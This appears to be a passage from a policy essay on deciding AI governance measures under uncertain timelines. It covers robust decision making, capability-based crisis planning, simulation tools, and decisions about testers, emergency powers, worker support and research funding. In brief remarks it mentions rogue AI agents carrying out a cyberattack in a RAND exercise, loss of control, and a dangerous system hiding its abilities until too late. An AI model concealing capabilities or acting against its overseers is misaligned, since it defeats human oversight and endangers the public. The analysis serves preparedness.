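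Two months after Schneider's article, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the 40 scenarios in the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. That report gave the reasoning that some uncertainty can't be quantified because it comes from things the modellers don't know about and so have left out.

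Researchers at RAND developed this argument further. *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change* (Lempert and Schlesinger, 2000) accepts that personal probabilities can be meaningful but objects to using them to calculate a single best policy, for two reasons. First, the calculation assumes one decision-maker with one set of expectations, but climate policy needs the consent of many people, and each will choose odds that favour the policy they already want. Second, a policy tuned to the expected future can fail badly if something unlikely happens.

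Forecasts of what the 1997 Kyoto agreement on emissions would cost the United States ranged from up to 3 per cent of national income to a small gain. They reached only a little over ten years ahead, and they differed largely because the forecasters had made different, plausible assumptions. AI forecasts can be criticised for the same dependence on assumptions.

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, add that people tend to mistake a probability for a measurement. A figure of 20 per cent for early arrival looks the same whether it comes from fifty years of insurance claims or from one thoughtful person's judgement. This matters most when a small change in the odds would change the decision. In the table with the late warning and Ord's odds, for example, raising the chance of early arrival from 20 to 33 per cent, and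 lowering the chance of late arrival to match, would switch the agency's best plan from waiting to rushing.

Ord could reply that the agency should then study the odds more closely, since so much depends on them. That is partly right, but he also thinks the evidence will not settle the date before the events happen, so closer study may not help much.

### Robust decision making, step by step

The RAND group's alternative is robust decision making. The analyst starts with the available policies, asks what would make each one fail, and brings in probabilities only at the end, if at all. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example, in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-saving technology.

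1. They built a computer model in which many simulated buyers choose how to use energy, and in which those choices affect the economy and later policy.
2. They picked three policies to compare: a tax alone, a subsidy alone and both together.
3. They set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity. The range for how strongly energy prices affect growth, for instance, ran from 0 to 0.1.
4. The possible combinations were far too many to run, so a search program picked 1,611 to stand for the rest. The researchers then varied only the five quantities that mattered most to the choice.
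5. They calculated the regret of each policy in each of the resulting futures.
6. They looked for the conditions that separated the futures where a policy did well from those where it did badly. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if buyers differed in what they wanted and if the new technology got cheaper with scale or buyers learned about it by using it.
7. They searched the full range of possibilities for cases that contradicted the result. An analyst who finds some can redesign the policy and start again.

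The agency could apply the sixth step to its own table without a computer. Suppose it accepts a 40 per cent chance of middle arrival and leaves the other probabilities open. If the warning comes in time, the staged plan has the highest average whenever the chance of early arrival is between 12.5 and 50 per cent. Advisers who put that chance at 15 and 45 per cent would choose the same plan, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. An adviser who puts it at 60 per cent would choose a different plan, so the agency knows to spend its time on the chance of early arrival. Lempert and colleagues present their climate results in this way, as the odds someone would have to believe before abandoning the proposed strategy.

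The best-known result of this kind favours adaptive plans. Lempert and his co-workers compared three climate strategies in a simulation: doing little, holding emissions near their 1990 level, and starting between the two with the option of speeding up if damage rose or clean technology got cheaper. The adaptive strategy did significantly better on average than either fixed one unless predictions were about 95 per cent accurate. Lempert and Schlesinger attribute this to the fact that a fixed policy fails severely when its assumptions are wrong, while an adaptive one can correct itself. The accuracy required depends on the case. In the agency's original table, if arrival could only be early or late, rushing would be best once the chance of early arrival passed two-thirds, and waiting would be best once the chance of late arrival passed three-quarters.

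Lempert and colleagues admit that their method is in many respects more subjective than starting from probabilities, because analysts choose the models, the ranges and the strategies to compare. But they argue that it gives analysts a better incentive. Looking for a plan's weaknesses gives an analyst a reason to consider more futures, whereas trying to predict makes the analyst want to narrow the uncertainty and perhaps understate it. Lempert and colleagues recommend the orthodox method where science can set clear limits to the problem, or where there are few ways to hedge.

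### Are the probabilities only hidden?

Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds gives each of them equal weight, and Mogensen and Thorstad raise the same worry about counting sets of odds. In the agency's table of four sets of odds, the staged plan is best under two sets, and rushing and waiting are each best under one. If officials count this as two votes out of four for the staged plan, they give every set equal weight. Averaging the four sets with equal weights gives odds of 34/25/41, so the agency has a single set of probabilities after all. The statistician Leonard Savage made a general version of this objection decades ago.

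One reply is that the four sets of odds need not be rival guesses at one correct answer. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is thin, even an ideally rational person would have no precise odds, and that the whole collection of sets correctly describes what that person believes. On this view no single set is the true one, so the weight on a set is not the probability that it is true, and the average has no special standing. Mogensen and Thorstad set out this defence themselves and are unsure how many people it will persuade. Writers on robust decision making often call the odds "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The defence also fails when planners count futures instead of sets of odds, because exactly one future will happen and a weight on it looks just like a probability.

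### Why settle for good enough?

Robust decision making usually favours plans that are satisfactory in many futures over plans that are best in many. Mogensen and Thorstad ask why. The economist Herbert Simon defended settling for good enough, or satisficing, as a way to stop searching when more searching takes too much time or effort. That defence doesn't apply here, because the agency already has three plans to choose from. Satisficing also seems to allow an official to pick one plan when another does better in every future, provided both are good enough.

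## Matching the method to the decision

An agency could decide separately whether to rush, delay or stage each measure in its plan, rather than choosing one approach for all of them. Testers, emergency powers and help for people who lose their jobs take different amounts of time to set up, and different evidence would show that each is needed. Several proposals for AI strategy combine scenarios, trend extrapolation and adaptive pathways in this way.

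### Sorting policies by timeline

Sarma and colleagues would use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to pick a date. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the dates would change if investment fell, because planners can't judge what a policy would achieve from a date alone. They consider some policies worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a quite different technology, including building technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. The value of other policies depends on the timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements assume early arrival, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes late arrival.

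Different policies call for different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, because a system that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Labour policy can respond to observed job losses and wage changes. Support for research and infrastructure should continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

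This sorting is less helpful for the emergency powers, which belong partly in each group. Halting training next year makes sense only if AI arrives early, but a dormant law does little harm if AI arrives late, so the agency has to sort the parts of the policy separately. Forecasts also still affect the decision. Sarma and colleagues tell security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is far worse than preparing too early.

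### Avoiding disaster first

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will keep its lead, is itself a serious danger to the United States. Drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, they recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Their priorities are to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

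This resembles choosing the plan with the smallest regret, and it doesn't require a timeline. It may appeal to governments that care mainly about competition, since RAND argues in related work that resilience to AI incidents can be a strategic advantage. But if transformative AI arrives within two years, slowing it down may be the only way to avoid disaster, and a government that hasn't prepared to do that won't be able to.

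### Planning by capability

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to applying robust decision making to AI. It focuses on what a government must be able to do in a crisis rather than ranking crises by likelihood. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19.

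Their library has 28 scenarios, which cover loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks. They deliberately chose varied scenarios, including unlikely ones. They then listed 65 government capabilities, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each scenario, they asked whether a capability would help, whether a government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, and what harm using it would do.

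The team did the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. They judged that a government mostly could not improvise 12 of the 13 during a crisis. Coordination among institutions and joint international action ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried. If that holds in a larger study, a government could start on coordination before its advisers agree about the odds.

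However, most of the scenarios fit the British government's Take-Off future better than Slow Burn, so a simple count implicitly gives more weight to preparations for fast progress. Mengesha and colleagues also say that their method shows what a government should hold, but not when to invest in it.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding when to tighten controls on AI. Ministries, courts and regulators monitor AI capabilities, and stricter controls or suspensions take effect automatically when certain abilities or patterns of incidents appear. Officials also review the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier intends the framework to work whether progress slows, continues or accelerates, but offers no empirical test of it. Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic responses are wise.

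### Simulating thousands of futures

A full robust analysis, like the one that compared carbon taxes and subsidies, would replace the 28 written scenarios with thousands generated by a computer. Analysts call this exploratory modelling because they run the model to find where policies fail, without treating any single run as a prediction.

Even a very small model can be useful. Suppose the agency sets the trigger at 40-hour tasks and runs the warning-time formula with doubling times of 2 to 7 months and danger levels of 500 to 8,000 hours. If the emergency powers take 18 months to work, they come too late whenever the doubling time is below 2.3 months and in time whenever it is above 5 months. Between those values, the result depends on the danger level. If the powers take six months, they come in time in every case. So the agency would do better to speed up its response than to argue about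 the danger level.

But the companies in this model never react to the policy. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes a laboratory for simulating regulation that would include such reactions. It would need:

- companies and other actors with their own decision rules, based on real data
- the market, the technology and the existing laws they work under
- proposed regulations, entered as changes to those conditions
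- measures of harm and innovation, and of side effects such as companies complying only on paper

The decision rules are the hardest part because governments have rarely restricted a leading AI company, so researchers have few cases from which to learn how companies respond.

Researchers have built some of the parts. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) presents a working simulation of the evaluation of AI systems. It could be used to study how well audits enforce voluntary commitments, which matters to the agency. A company would promise to spend a set amount on safety, and a regulator would later check and penalise a broken promise. The researchers have not yet run this as a full study, and they intend the simulation to show which actors matter most, not to predict the size of an effect. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) introduces PolicyCast, in which language models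 play the groups a policy affects. It draws on 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses to forecast whether a policy will pass and who will gain or lose. That could help the agency judge whether its bill would pass, but not whether the bill would work in many different futures.

Nobody appears to have built a model that tests AI policies across thousands of futures to find the conditions in which they fail. If somebody did, agencies that all relied on it would share its mistakes.

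### Four decisions

For now, the agency has to match methods to decisions by judgement. It can ask whether the decision is reversible, how long the measure takes to work, and whether a clear signal would show when the measure is needed.

| Decision | Reversible? | Lead time | Readable signal? | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund evaluators | Yes, but a disbanded team is slow to rebuild | About two years | Yes | Trend extrapolation |
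| Pass emergency powers to halt training | The law is, but harm it would have prevented may not be | 18 months or more | Only partly | Scenario planning |
| Support displaced workers | Mostly | Years to build the system, much less to raise payments | Yes, but late | Adaptive pathway |
| Fund long-term research fields | The spending is, but lost years are not | Often ten years or more | No | Odds over a wide range of dates |

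Nearly every scenario supports having a team to test AI systems, so the harder question for an agency is how large the team should be. Trend extrapolation works well here because the agency needs to look only about two years ahead. If each examination takes six weeks, one group of testers can handle eight or nine systems a year. Suppose companies now release ten a year. If releases grow by half each year, there will be 22 or 23 in two years and the agency will need three groups. If releases double each year, there will be 40 and it will need five. The agency could hire three groups now and get approval to hire two more if releases reach a set number. Scenarios also show that testers are of little use if companies refuse them access.

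None of the three methods can show whether the agency's tests measure the right abilities. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 could guess the missing answer options in a well-known test 57 per cent of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. The agency would need to keep its own tests secret and replace them often.

**Emergency powers.** The agency cannot wait for a warning sign before it asks for emergency powers, because the emergency could arrive before the law passes. The decision to pass them therefore rests on scenarios, which show the futures in which the powers would be needed and whether ministers could use them to reach everyone who holds a dangerous system. An adaptive pathway then governs their use, with a trigger and a named official who must respond to it. Trends help the agency estimate how fast AI could plausibly advance, and therefore how quickly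 the official must act.

All three methods fail if officials cannot tell whose system is causing the harm. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, a RAND exercise, participants played senior security advisers to the American president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that a key need was to work out who or what was responsible. Without an answer, officials would have to halt every company's training or guess whose to halt. The methods would also fail if a dangerous system hid its abilities until it was too late to stop it.

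**Displaced workers.** Support for displaced workers suits an adaptive pathway best, because governments already measure employment and wages and can increase support in steps. A trigger could raise benefits automatically when unemployment passes a set level. Sarma and colleagues warn that governments have to build the system first, since retraining programmes, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and room in the budget all take years of legislative and administrative work.

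Scenarios show how large an unemployment benefit system might have to be. Suppose a tax on wages pays unemployed people half their former wage. The tax has to be about 2.6 per cent of wages at 5 per cent unemployment, but 12.5 per cent at 20 per cent unemployment, because more people claim and fewer pay in. A government that had planned only for ordinary recessions would run out of money when it needed the system most. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) draws on 26 games about severe economic disruption to list the preparations that participants thought necessary for a period in which economic stability, public trust in institutions and control of the technology might all collapse.

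Trend extrapolation adds little because there is no long record of AI displacing workers. None of the methods would help much if AI replaced people in most office work at once. Retraining assumes that comparable new jobs will appear, and Sarma and colleagues think they might not in that case. The government would then have to decide how to share income in an economy with much less paid work, and an unemployment trigger can't settle that.

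In long-term research, a signal that a new field is needed would probably come too late to start one. The funding agency therefore needs odds over a wide range of dates, which extending a single trend won't supply. Suppose one field would produce results worth 100 in twelve years and another would produce results worth 60 in three years, and both are worthless if transformative AI arrives first. On Ord's odds, the slow field is worth about 50 and the quick one about 54. Someone who puts an 80 per cent chance on arrival after 2038 would value the slow field at 80 and the quick one at no more than 60, while someone who puts that chance at 5 per cent would value the slow field at 5. A funder whose advisers disagree this much has good reason to support both.

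Scenarios can help the funder look for fields that would still matter if AI took an unexpected form. Triggers are less useful, because cutting a field's funding whenever forecasts shorten would scatter researchers who took years to train. None of the methods can predict which field will turn out to matter, so the funder is partly betting on people and ideas.

### The objection to no-regret lists

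When planners can't agree about the future, they often recommend no-regret measures, which are worth taking whatever happens. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, gives six policy options that came out of a discussion of such measures in the United States Capitol with about 80 people from government, industry and research. The options are clearer definitions and warning signs, government capacity to test AI, war games, information sharing with companies, a coordination hub, and closer work with allies, but none of them would let the government stop a training run.

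Critics can object that the lists favour cheap measures and put off the hard choices. A measure that imposes large costs on someone, or that matters only in a few futures, will rarely get onto such a list. Mengesha and colleagues rank coordination first when a capability only has to help without doing great harm. When it has to change the course of the crisis, getting institutions to work together qualifies in only 4 per cent of scenarios, and containing a system already in use ranks first with 32 per cent. A government that worked down the no-regret list until its money ran out could be well coordinated and still be unable to contain the system. Mengesha explains that governments and companies tend to neglect the harder measures because everyone benefits from standby capacity, but only some have to pay for it or slow down.

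Defenders of the lists reply that the hard measures depend on the easy ones. In some scenarios where people lose control of AI, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute, so a government that could legally halt training might still fail if it lacked testers or working contacts with companies. The easy measures can also begin while people are still arguing about the hard ones.

This reply justifies doing the easy things first, but not stopping there. The hard choices need deadlines too. London's planners set one when they committed to deciding the future of the Thames Barrier by 2040. A legislature could, for instance, schedule a vote on emergency powers within a year of funding the testers.

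Scenarios can also present ministers with a hard choice. For example, *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends a delay that few people would call a no-regret measure, because it comes with a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which rivals could evidently destroy each other's AI computers.
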